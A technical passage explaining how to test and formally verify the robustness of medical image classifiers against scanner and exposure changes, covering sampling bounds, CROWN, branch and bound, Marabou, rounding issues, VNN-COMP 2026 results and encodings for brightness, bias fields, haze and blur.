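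*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, University of Warwick, July 2026) applied this measure to small images of bowel tissue. A ResNet-18 network sorted the images into nine classes and was correct for 90.7 per cent of the clean test images. Its average probabilistic robustness was 77.0 per cent for changes of colour saturation, 66.0 per cent for poor focus, 40.2 per cent for motion blur, and 62.8 and 76.8 per cent for the two directions of brightness change. A larger network, ResNet-50, was more accurate on clean images, but its average robustness to motion blur was still only 40.7 per cent.

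The drop under motion blur is large, but it is unclear what it means for a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues evaluated only one collection, PathMNIST, and do not state how strong the blur was or how many versions of each image they drew. The average also does not show how the errors are distributed. An average of 40 per cent could mean that every image fails in 60 per cent of its versions, or that 60 per cent of the images always fail and the rest never do. Taking another image might help in the first case but would not in the second. Reporting R for each image, separately for tumours and harmless tissue, would distinguish these cases.

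Zhang and colleagues also describe the measure as the probability that the prediction stays the same. A network that calls a tumour harmless in every version would score a perfect 1 under this description, as it would under the looser definition of local robustness, but it scores 0 under the formula.

### How many versions to draw

Suppose that a tester draws n versions of one image and the network gets all of them right. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

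(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With 300 draws and no failures, the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 draws per image.

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. With one failure in 3,000 draws, the tester can claim only that the failure rate is below 0.16 per cent. The tester has to fix the number of draws in advance, because adding draws until the result looks good enough gives several chances to succeed by luck.

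Making 3,000 draws for each of the 130 cancers in the Swiss screening study would take 390,000 runs of the network, or about an hour at 100 images per second. With 95 per cent confidence for each image, six or seven of the 130 bounds could be wrong. To be 95 per cent confident that all 130 bounds are correct, the tester would need about 7,900 draws per image.

Drawing one version of each of 3,000 different images saves time, but if none of them fails, this bounds only the average failure rate over patients like those in the sample, not the rate for any particular patient. For example, if one image in 2,000 failed in every version and the others never failed, the average would be only 0.05 per cent.

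The bound also applies only to the chosen distribution. Suppose a network misses a certain melanoma whenever the photograph is more than 18 grey levels too bright. The failure rate is 5 per cent if all shifts between −20 and +20 are equally likely, zero if the limits are −10 and +10, and 3.6 per cent if the shifts follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. More draws would make these estimates more precise, but they cannot be used to determine which distribution is right for a clinic.

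### Random draws and worst-case searches

A worst-case search looks for the version with the smallest margin instead of drawing versions at random. It usually starts from the original image, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the margin, changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the margin, and repeats. If the margin becomes negative, the search has found a counterexample.

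The two methods can give very different results when a change has many parameters. Suppose a network fails only if all 16 coefficients of a bias field lie in the upper half of their ranges. With independent draws, this happens on average once in 65,536 versions, so 3,000 draws have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding a failure. A search that raises each coefficient whenever this lowers the margin could find one in a few steps. For a brightness shift, which has only one parameter, stepping through its range in small increments is simple and will usually find any failure that matters.

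Whether such a rare failure matters depends on the equipment. Peng and colleagues prefer random noise to deliberate attacks because the exact pattern an attack constructs may almost never occur in a clinic. This argument is reasonable for grain, which differs in every exposure, but weaker for a bias field, because a faulty coil may push many coefficients in the same direction. Drawing the coefficients independently would then make a common fault look extremely rare.

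Random sampling is weaker still for settings that stay the same for months. If one mammography machine in 100 has a processing package that makes the network miss a certain kind of cancer, the failure rate over randomly drawn settings is 1 per cent. But at the site with that machine, the network will miss the cancer in every woman who has it. A tester should therefore run every package and dose level that the survey found, and use random draws only for what varies between exposures, such as noise and small movements.

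A tester can also search over the camera's processing settings. Oala and colleagues wrote the processing as a chain of formulas so that a program can calculate how each setting affects the network's error. The tester can then look for the most harmful combination of settings that the camera permits, and every counterexample is an image that the processing could produce.

A counterexample proves that a specification is false and gives the developer an image to study. However, a search can miss one by stopping at a point where every small step raises the margin, even though a failure lies elsewhere in the set. A search that finds no counterexample therefore does not prove the specification true, and unlike random draws, it does not bound the failure rate.

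## Proving that no image in a set changes the diagnosis

A verifier can settle whether a counterexample exists because it calculates with ranges of values instead of single images. The methods below work on networks made of linear layers and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Convolutional layers count as linear because each filter response is a weighted sum of pixels. A very small example shows how the methods differ. Its only input is a number t between −1 and 1, which could stand for a brightness change, from the darkest version of a melanoma photograph to the brightest. Two ReLU units and a weighted sum turn t into the margin y of "melanoma" over "naevus":

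h₁ = ReLU(t), h₂ = ReLU(−t)

y = 1.2 − h₁ − h₂

When t is positive, h₁ equals t and h₂ is zero. When t is negative, h₁ is zero and h₂ equals −t. Their sum is therefore the absolute value of t, which is at most 1, so the margin never falls below 0.2 and the network is robust over the whole range. A person can see this at once, but a verifier needs a procedure that also works for networks with many thousands of units.

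### Interval bounds

The simplest procedure records a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network, layer by layer. It calculates the lower bound of a weighted sum from the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. If the input to a ReLU unit lies between l and u, its output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u).

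In the example, t and −t both lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1. The lower bound on the margin is 1.2 − 1 − 1 = −0.8. A negative margin would mean a wrong diagnosis, so this bound does not prove whether the diagnosis is correct for every image in the set.

The bound is correct but too pessimistic, because it allows h₁ and h₂ to be 1 at the same time, which would require t to be both 1 and −1. Interval bounds don't capture the fact that the two units depend on the same input. In a deep network the resulting error builds up from layer to layer, and the final range is often too wide to be useful. However, the calculation is fast, taking about as long as running the network twice.

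### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps the connection to the input by enclosing each ReLU unit between two straight lines. Suppose the number z that enters a unit lies between a negative value l and a positive value u. The graph of ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises, so the straight line between its two end points never runs below it:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

From below, any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do:

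ReLU(z) ≥ αz

In the example, the upper lines are h₁ ≤ (t + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − t)/2. The verifier adds them, which cancels t and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.2, which proves that no image in the set changes the diagnosis.

In a deeper network, the verifier starts from the margin and works backwards. It replaces each unit in the last layer with a line, using the upper line if the unit lowers the margin and the lower line if the unit raises it. It then does the same for each earlier layer until the bound is a weighted sum of the inputs, whose minimum is easy to calculate. The best-known version of this method is CROWN. The documentation for *verifyNetworkRobustness*, a function in MathWorks' engineering software MATLAB, treats CROWN as equivalent to another method, DeepPoly.

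The slope of the lower line can decide whether a proof succeeds. Consider a different margin over the same range of t:

y = 0.6 − ReLU(t) + 2·ReLU(t − 0.5)

Its true minimum is 0.1, at t = 0.5. With a slope of 0 for the second unit, the bound is only −0.4. A slope of 0.25 gives the best possible bound, −0.15, but this is still too low to prove the property, even though the property is true. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes step by step to raise the bound. According to MathWorks, this gives tighter bounds but takes longer and needs more memory.

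### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides a problem that is too hard into easier parts and proves each part separately. In the first example, intervals alone are enough after a split at t = 0. For t between 0 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ is exactly 0, so the margin is at least 0.2. For t between −1 and 0, h₁ and h₂ swap roles and the same bound holds. The two halves contain every possible t, so the two proofs cover the whole set.

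The same split completes the second example. For t below 0, both units output zero and the margin is 0.6. For t above 0, the first unit outputs t, so the verifier no longer needs a line for it. A slope of 0.5 for the second unit then gives a margin of at least 0.1.

A full run repeats the following steps:

1. Calculate a lower bound on the margin for one part of the problem. If it is positive, that part is proved.
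2. If it is not, try some concrete inputs from that part. If one has a negative margin, stop and report a counterexample.
3. Otherwise choose a ReLU unit whose input could be either positive or negative, and split the part into those two cases.
4. Continue until every part is proved or time runs out.

α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the most recent verification competition, works roughly this way. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the β part builds the sign conditions from each split into the line calculation, which runs quickly on a graphics processor. The tool also adds constraints to tighten the bounds, and for smaller networks it can pass the problem to a general-purpose optimisation program.

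### Why the cost can explode

Only undecided units, those whose input may be positive or negative, need a split. A unit whose input has a fixed sign is linear and needs no approximation. With k undecided units there are up to 2ᵏ cases, about a million for 20 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Isac (2026), in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, notes that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that no known method avoids such growth in the worst case.

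Verification usually avoids the worst case because a good bound often rules out a huge number of cases at once. One long-standing benchmark consists of networks with 300 ReLU units that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 of its properties, with a time limit of about two minutes per property.

The number of undecided units depends on the size of the perturbation set as well as on the network. In the first example, if t is restricted to values between 0.2 and 1, both signs are fixed from the start and intervals prove the property without a split. A wider range of brightness therefore makes a proof harder, because the true margin may be smaller and more units are undecided.

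The Relusplitter benchmark isolates the effect of undecided units. It rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more units with undecided signs, which makes the same property harder to verify. Two classifiers that give identical answers on every image can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to verify.

When the altered images depend on only a few numbers, the verifier can split the ranges of those numbers instead of splitting on the signs of the units. PyRAT, a French tool, does this for smaller problems. This approach suits an exposure change with one parameter much better than a set in which 50,000 pixels vary independently.

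Memory is another limit. Duong's *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* proposes cutting a large network into sections and verifying them one at a time. The verifier proves a statement about the output of one section, then uses it as the starting point for the next. In the first example, the verifier could prove that h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 for the first section, then use this to prove that the margin is at least 0.2 in the second. The weaker statement that each unit lies between 0 and 1 would not be enough, so the method refines its statements repeatedly. On seven networks with 140 specifications, it verified nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers that treated each network as a whole.

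### Constraint solving with Marabou

Marabou is a verifier that treats the question as a search for numbers that meet a list of conditions. Isac's tutorial divides these into linear equations, upper and lower limits for every variable, and the ReLU relations. For the first example, the list is:

y = 1.2 − h₁ − h₂

−1 ≤ t ≤ 1, 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 1

h₁ = ReLU(t), h₂ = ReLU(−t)

y ≤ 0

The last line describes the violation. Marabou first ignores the ReLU relations, which leaves a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. One solution is t = 0, h₁ = h₂ = 0.6 and y = 0. Marabou then checks this solution against the ReLU relations, which fail because ReLU(0) is 0, not 0.6.

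It therefore splits on the sign of t. For t ≥ 0, the relations become h₁ = t and h₂ = 0, so the margin is 1.2 − t. This is zero or less only if t is at least 1.2, but t can't exceed 1. The case t ≤ 0 leads to a similar contradiction, so no violation exists and the property is proved.

If the constant were 0.9 instead of 1.2, the property would be false. The solver could then find the counterexample t = 1, h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and y = −0.1, which satisfies every condition, including the ReLU relations.

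Marabou is closer to branch and bound than it may seem. It also uses linear relaxation to fix the signs of units and detect contradictions early, and it postpones each split for as long as possible. In the first example, the relaxed bounds would rule out a violation before any split. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, adds a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of signs leads to a contradiction, the program records the cause and avoids the same combination elsewhere in the search.

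### Proved, violated or unknown

MATLAB labels a verifier's three possible outcomes "verified", "violated" and "unproven". A tester can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof of thousands of cases is far harder to check, so its value depends on the verifier being sound.

A sound verifier never certifies a false property. Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound in exact arithmetic because the true value always lies within the calculated range. They are incomplete because they may fail to prove a true property, as both examples showed. A complete verifier always reaches the right answer if it has enough time. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks, because once the sign of every unit is fixed, the network is linear and a linear program can decide the property exactly. In practice, complete tools can run out of time and return "unknown".

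MathWorks gives an example with 500 images of handwritten digits and a network apparently trained for robustness. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1, a tenth of the brightness range. CROWN proved 38 images robust, found no violations and left 462 undecided. In another example, MathWorks used α-CROWN with a limit of 0.01, which proved 493 images robust, found violations for two and left five undecided. The two examples differed in both the method and the size of the change allowed, so they do not show how much α-CROWN helped.

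A network without such training can fail on much smaller changes. MathWorks also tested a second digit network, whose name suggests ordinary training, on 20 images with changes limited to 0.01. The software proved four images robust, found counterexamples for 13 and could not decide the other three.

A report should give the numbers of proofs, counterexamples and undecided cases, separately for cancers and benign lesions. An undecided melanoma has been neither proved safe nor shown to fail, but it looks safe if the report gives only the number of counterexamples, and like a failure if it gives only the number of proofs.

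Some tools report "unsatisfiable" without a proof. SobolBox, an entrant in the competition, estimates the range of outputs from sampled inputs and reports "unsatisfiable" if that range excludes a violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". On large networks, two other entrants, NNV and n2v, can use a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. A tester should therefore record both the tool and the method that produced each answer.

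Software errors can make a verifier unsound even if its method is correct. Developers look for such errors using problems with known answers. One benchmark contains networks built from logic puzzles, and another contains counterexamples hidden where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. A stronger safeguard is a proof file that a separate, simpler program can check. Marabou can optionally produce such proofs, and the organisers of the competition hope to eventually require them from all tools.

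### How rounding can spoil a proof

Because computers round intermediate results, the order of a calculation can change the answer. The 32-bit format common in neural networks keeps about seven significant digits. In this format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 when the computer works from left to right, because 100,000,001 is rounded to 100,000,000. If it subtracts the large numbers first, the answer is 1. Different processors may add the terms of a layer's weighted sums in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same image on two machines.

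Rounding can push the verifier's bound slightly above the true minimum, and it can push the hospital's output slightly below the exact value. MathWorks warns that accumulated errors can, in rare cases, put the network's output outside the calculated bounds, and that this can also happen when software converts the network into C or C++ code. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) argue in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that safety-critical uses require a proof about the software itself, including its rounding and other low-level details.

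Counterexamples are affected too. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a specification on one machine but not on another. They published two sets of competition results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by at most 0.000001.

Such a tolerance can allow two tools to give opposite answers and both count as correct. For example, if the smallest possible margin is 0.0000005, the property "always above zero" is true, but a counterexample with that margin would still pass the relaxed check. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to lie exactly within the specified set of inputs. If the counterexample's output fell short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it kept its points, but the counterexample did not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

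A proved margin of 0.2 is far larger than ordinary rounding errors, but a margin of 0.0000001 may not be. A tester can set the verifier to prove that the margin stays above a small reserve, such as 0.001, instead of zero. This reduces the risk from rounding but does not replace a proof about the rounded calculation. PyRAT can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The tester should also rerun every counterexample in the software the hospital uses.

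### What the tools achieved in July 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition is the main public comparison of verifiers. Its organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon on July 24. They tested thirteen tools, compared with seven in 2025, on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, an incorrect answer lost 150, and "unknown" earned nothing. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, regardless of how many problems the benchmark contained.

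The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The table shows the top six tools and SuperSimple, which finished ninth.

| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Reported proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
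| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 52.7% | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |

Penalised answers include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false results, so NeuralSAT's 94 may not all be false proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a new tool that developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The organisers penalised none of its answers.

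SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without splitting. It found nearly as many counterexamples as the winner but only about a quarter as many proofs. Much of the gap in proofs probably comes from branch and bound, although the winner, unlike SuperSimple, also ran on a graphics processor.

The winner's 93.8 per cent is not the success rate a hospital should expect. Almost a third of the problems (1,080) came from one benchmark of tiny text classifiers, each with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. The winner solved all of these, and without them its share falls to 90.9 per cent. Other benchmarks are harder than everyday use because their designers removed the images whose results CROWN could easily prove. On one such benchmark, which uses small colour photographs in 100 classes, α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 problems.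 Some teams also proposed benchmarks themselves, including the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed seven of the 24, and teams could tune their tools to each benchmark.

Six image classifiers give a better idea of success rates because Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. All six were trained in ways designed to make proofs easier, and each image had a limit of 1,000 seconds. About 5 per cent of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer, including 14 per cent of the runs for one network. One classifier for small everyday photographs was correct on 83.5 per cent of images, and the tool proved that 66.0 per cent were both correctly classified and robust to changes of up to two grey levels per pixel. For a classifier of the same design trained for changes of up to eight grey levels, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Nearly all the runs with the larger changes finished, but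 the classifier was often wrong even on unaltered images.

The largest network in the main track was VGG-16, with 138 million parameters. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values), a common size in medical imaging. The winner proved all 18 properties. Some allowed changes to every pixel and others to only one, but Ladner and colleagues do not state how large the changes were. The largest input, with about 1.2 million values, was in a smaller second track. All six of its problems ended in counterexamples, so the competition provides no example of a proof at that size.

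Under the rules, the organisers reject a proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go undetected. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on two small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, while the next best tool reported 123. This may be a real advance, but the designers removed most images with known counterexamples from the benchmark, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose tools that report false proofs. The organisers also penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

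None of the benchmarks in either track contains medical images. The closest are the text classifiers, some of which screen questions to medical chatbots. A few benchmarks test changes that resemble acquisition variation, such as small camera movements and bias fields on everyday photographs. The competition shows that verifiers can handle networks of a useful size, but it did not measure how often they succeed on tumour classifiers when the scanner changes.

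### Tools an engineer can use now

Alongside the VNN-LIB specification, most verifiers read the network from an ONNX file, a common exchange format that the main machine-learning programs can export.

| Tool | What it reads | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | ONNX or PyTorch network, VNN-LIB specification | Ordinary or graphics processor; a licence for the optimisation program Gurobi for some problems |
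| Marabou | ONNX network, VNN-LIB specification or conditions written in Python | Installation with one command (`pip install maraboupy`) |
| MATLAB | Its own networks; ONNX and PyTorch since version R2026a | MATLAB and add-ons |
| PyRAT | ONNX network, VNN-LIB specification | Closed-source licence, free for academic research |
| n2v | ONNX or PyTorch network, VNN-LIB specification | Nothing commercial; fully open source |

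α,β-CROWN is the natural first choice for a convolutional classifier because of its results on image benchmarks. Marabou is convenient for small networks and unusual conditions, although Isac warns that the documentation for its Python version is out of date. MATLAB's function can check for one specific misdiagnosis, such as melanoma being classified as naevus, and can report a separate result for every class. Both features are useful for checking a list of dangerous misdiagnoses, but they work only with MATLAB's own network format. For ONNX and PyTorch networks, the function runs α,β-CROWN in the background.

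An engineer should check that the tool supports every layer in the classifier, since several tools support only certain layer types. The network must also end before the softmax step. Recent versions of MATLAB skip this step automatically for MATLAB networks, but the engineer must save an ONNX or PyTorch file without it.

A certificate should also name the versions of VNN-LIB, ONNX and the verifier, along with the processor that ran the verifier. VNN-LIB 2.0 is new but already widely used, and every benchmark in the main track came in both 1.0 and 2.0. However, some tools reverted to 1.0 when they encountered an unrecognised instruction. Roy and colleagues also point out that the meaning of an ONNX file is defined only informally and keeps changing.

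Before using a verifier on a medical classifier, the engineer can test the whole process, from export to verification, on the two-unit example. The verifier should return "unsatisfiable" for a constant of 1.2, and "satisfiable" for 0.9, with a counterexample near t = 1 or t = −1. A wrong answer in either case would reveal a mistake in the export, the specification or the installation.

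## Putting exposure and scanner changes into a verifier

A standard query gives the verifier a separate range for every pixel, but exposure and scanner changes affect many pixels together. A brighter lamp lightens a whole skin photograph, and an uneven MRI coil makes a slice gradually darker towards one side. Engineers describe such changes by adding a layer in front of the network. This layer takes the few numbers that define the change, such as the size of a brightness shift, and outputs the altered image, which the network then classifies. The query sets ranges for those numbers instead of for the pixels.

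### Building the extra layer

The extra layer is linear. For a brightness shift b, pixel i of the altered image is

x′ᵢ = 1·b + xᵢ

Every weight is 1, and the constants are the brightnesses of the original image. The image has therefore moved from the input into the layer itself, so the tester needs a new layer for each image, while the classifier behind it stays the same. For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, a standard query needs 1,568 lines of pixel limits. With the extra layer, it needs two:

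```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  B real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [7]))

(assert (>= B[0] -0.1))
(assert (<= B[0] 0.1))
```

The violation condition follows as before.

A bias field works the same way, although the polynomials in x·B(a) + B(c) contain squares and cubes of the pixel's position. The position and the original brightness of a pixel never change during a query. Only the coefficients vary, and the altered pixel in row i of n and column j of m is a weighted sum of them:

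x′ = Σ [x·(i/n)^t·(j/m)^g]·a_tg + Σ [(i/n)^t·(j/m)^g]·c_tg

A third-order field has 16 multiplicative and 16 additive coefficients, so the layer has 32 inputs, however large the image is. For a pixel with a brightness of 0.6, halfway down the image and a quarter of the way across, the weights are 0.6 for a₀₀, 0.3 for a₁₀ and 0.15 for a₀₁, and the corresponding additive weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Setting a₀₀ to 1 and everything else to 0 returns the original image.

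Several other changes fit the same pattern:

| Change | Input | Weight for a pixel of brightness x | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | b | 1 | x |
| Contrast around the mean m | c | x − m | m |
| Haze of brightness C | h | C − x | x |
| Blur | z | blurred value − x | x |

Shifted pixels can leave the range from 0 to 1. Henriksen and Lomuscio cut them off with two ReLU steps that any verifier for such networks can process:

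clip(v) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(v))

These steps add undecided units only for pixels that might cross a limit. If the hospital's software subtracts a fixed number from every pixel or divides every pixel by a fixed number, that step belongs after the cut-off, as it does in practice.

### Why the pixels need a shared input

Suppose a lesion pixel has a brightness of 0.6, the background pixel next to it has a brightness of 0.5, and each can shift by up to 0.1. A real brightness shift changes both pixels by the same amount, so their difference stays at 0.1. If each pixel has its own range, the lesion pixel can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and the background pixel anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, so their difference can be anything from −0.1 to 0.3. These ranges include images in which the lesion is darker than its surroundings, which no brightness shift could produce.

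The same difference arises in every unit of the classifier's first layer. If a unit has weights wᵢ, a shared shift of up to λ changes its input by at most λ·|Σwᵢ|, while independent shifts can change it by up to λ·Σ|wᵢ|. A unit that subtracts background from lesion has weights 1 and −1, so for λ = 0.1 the two limits are 0 and 0.2. Edge and texture filters also have weights of both signs, so the gap can be large for them.

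Adding the layer isn't enough if the verifier uses plain interval bounds. Henriksen and Lomuscio proved in 2023 that interval bounds on the classifier's outputs are identical for a brightness shift of up to λ and for an L-infinity ball of size λ. The verifier computes intervals one layer at a time, and the added layer turns the range of the brightness shift b into the range from xᵢ − λ to xᵢ + λ for each pixel. Those ranges are the L-infinity ball, so the remaining calculation is the same. The theorem covers only brightness, but Henriksen and Lomuscio expect intervals to be similarly loose for higher-order fields.

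Linear relaxation avoids the problem because it tracks the dependence on b. Splitting the range of b also works. Cutting −0.1 to 0.1 into 20 equal pieces takes 20 short runs, and in each one intervals place the difference between lesion and background between 0.09 and 0.11. For a field with 16 coefficients, cutting every range into 20 would give about 7 × 10²⁰ pieces, so a verifier needs good linear bounds first and should split only where they fail.

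### A loose encoding in tool documentation

VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a documentation page for the verifier NNV, gives code for a bias field in MRI. The code multiplies the image by the lowest and highest field values at each pixel and uses the results as the lower and upper limits. The page describes the field as spatially smooth, but these limits let every pixel vary on its own, so an engineer who copies the example may lose the shared input without noticing.

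This encoding is sound because every image with a real bias field lies between the limits, so a proof for all images within the limits also covers the real fields. But it is loose. If the field may change brightness by up to 10 per cent, the lesion lies between 0.54 and 0.66 and the background between 0.45 and 0.55, so their difference can be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.21. Under a smooth field, neighbouring pixels are multiplied by almost the same factor, so the difference stays between about 0.09 and 0.11.

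A tester can therefore conclude little about the classifier from a failed proof with this encoding. A counterexample also needs checking, because it may be a patchwork of bright and dark pixels. The tester can look for coefficients that reproduce it, and if there are none, the image does not violate the intended specification.

With either encoding, it is useful to follow VeriVITAL's recommendation to run the network on the original image and the two limit images before starting the slower analysis. A polynomial field with a separate range for each coefficient can produce both limit images. The position terms are never negative, so setting all coefficients to their maximum gives the highest value at every pixel at once. A wrong answer on either image is therefore a real failure, found in a fraction of a second, but correct answers on both don't prove that the network classifies the images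 in between correctly.

### Proofs and training for bias fields

The first large test of this method on MRI networks was *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021), from Imperial College London and the Technical University of Munich. It presents VeriNetBF, a version of the verifier VeriNet that has the extra layer, runs on graphics processors and splits the input ranges. VeriNetBF could analyse networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLU units, though these figures don't show what share of scans it proved robust. The networks were trained on images from CIFAR-10 (small everyday photographs), ImageNet and fastMRI, a public collection of MRI scans from New York University.

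The limits on the coefficients need as much attention as the size of the network. In the 2021 scheme, the constant factor a₀₀ may range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and each of the other 15 coefficients from −ε/15 to ε/15. The VeriNet team used ε = 0.06 for its benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, which had a classifier with eight convolutional layers and a limit of five minutes per query. The constant factor could change the overall brightness by up to 6 per cent. But a drift from top to bottom that is the same in every column depends on only three of the other coefficients, each limited to 0.004, so it could not exceed 1.2 per cent. A scan that is 10 per cent too dark at the top and 10 per cent too bright at the bottom is far outside this set. A tester should calculate how much unevenness the coefficient limits allow and compare that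 with measurements from the scanner.

Ordinary training gives a verifier little to work with, so Henriksen and Lomuscio also trained networks for this property. Their program, ROBNET, adds a penalty to the usual training error:

total error = ordinary error + k · Σⱼ max(0, uⱼ)

Here uⱼ is a proved upper limit on how far the value for the wrong class j can exceed the value for the correct class under any field in the set, and k sets the weight of the penalty. An image stops contributing to the penalty once the program has proved it robust. Leaving harmless misclassifications out of the sum would focus training on dangerous ones, as a cost matrix does, but they did not try this.

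Their medical test used 7,023 brain MRI slices of 128 by 128 pixels. A network with 17 million parameters sorted the slices into four tumour classes. The fields were multiplicative only, so the extra layer had 16 inputs. One version of the training used interval bounds inside the network, and the other used linear bounds. The network with ordinary training classified 97.8 per cent of the test slices correctly.

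| Strength of the field | Ordinary training: certified | Interval training: accuracy | Interval training: certified | Linear training: accuracy | Linear training: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| 5 | 89.2% | 97.1% | 95.6% | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| 10 | 17.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 95.3% | 71.2% | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| 40 | 0.0% | 87.4% | 44.3% | 97.4% | 96.6% |

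At the highest strength, linear training raised the certified share from zero to 96.6 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. Henriksen and Lomuscio certified with linear bounds alone, without branch and bound, so the network with ordinary training may have been robust on some slices that they could not certify. A complete verifier might have proved some of these.

The paper gives no unit for the strengths. If they are percentages, a strength of 40 lets the constant factor range from 0.6 to 1.4, and if they are 255ths, from 0.84 to 1.16. Henriksen and Lomuscio also do not state whether slices from one patient could appear in both the training and the test data. Such overlap would make all the figures look better than they would be for new patients.

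The result may not carry over to harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, linear training at the same strength lowered the accuracy of a medium-sized network from 82.9 to 76.6 per cent, and only 62.9 per cent of images were certifiable. Interval training did much worse, with 46.3 per cent accuracy and 35.2 per cent of images certifiable.

Using few inputs keeps the computation manageable. According to Henriksen and Lomuscio's formula, computing the linear bounds for four classes and 16 inputs takes about as much work as 39 ordinary runs of the network. With one input for each of the 16,384 pixels, it would take as much work as nearly 33,000 runs. Even so, one pass through the MRI training images took about 140 seconds instead of five.

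### Haze, blur and CT kernels

In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea of a single shared input to haze on photographs of road signs. Haze moves every pixel towards one colour, as a fogged lens might in a skin photograph. They extended Marabou to handle haze and searched for the lowest haze level that changed a network's answer. For comparison, they also found the smallest L-infinity change that did so.

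The two measures can rank networks differently. On one image, the second of two networks withstood pixel changes three times as large as the first did (0.006 against 0.002), but the first withstood more haze (0.623 against 0.525, where 1 is a blank image). On another image, both networks had the same L-infinity radius of 0.002, yet one withstood twice as much haze as the other. These examples were selected from 30 images of one type of sign, but they show that a hospital can't assume the network with the larger L-infinity radius will also cope better with a fogged lens.

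For all 30 images, the proof gave the same haze limit as a simple search by testing, but only the proof rules out failures at lower haze levels.

In a larger test without proofs, one class of road sign seemed almost immune to haze because both networks assigned a completely blank image to that class. A skin classifier that labels a blank image benign could look equally robust on moles.

Paterson and colleagues tested contrast and blur but did not verify them. Their contrast formula, (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), is not linear in ε. Replacing 1/(1 − ε) with a new parameter c turns it into

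x′ = 0.5 + c·(x − 0.5)

which is linear in c, so a verifier can process it with the two clipping steps. A change that looks unsuitable for the extra layer may only need a different parameter.

Blur became verifiable through the same device. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, start from a filter that leaves the image unchanged and move in a straight line to one that blurs it fully. For diagonal motion blur over three pixels, the central weight falls from 1 to 1/3 while two weights on the diagonal rise from 0 to 1/3. Because the original image is fixed, so is the fully blurred one, and the altered image is a mixture of the two:

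x′ = (1 − z)·x + z·blur(x)

They tested this on a ResNet-18 network with 11.7 million parameters and 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows how many photographs they proved robust for every z from 0 to 1. All the others had counterexamples.

| Change | 3 × 3 filter | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur | 32 | 22 | 14 | 10 |
| Motion blur, 0° | 42 | 30 | 24 | 19 |
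| Sharpening | 46 | 43 | 40 | 40 |

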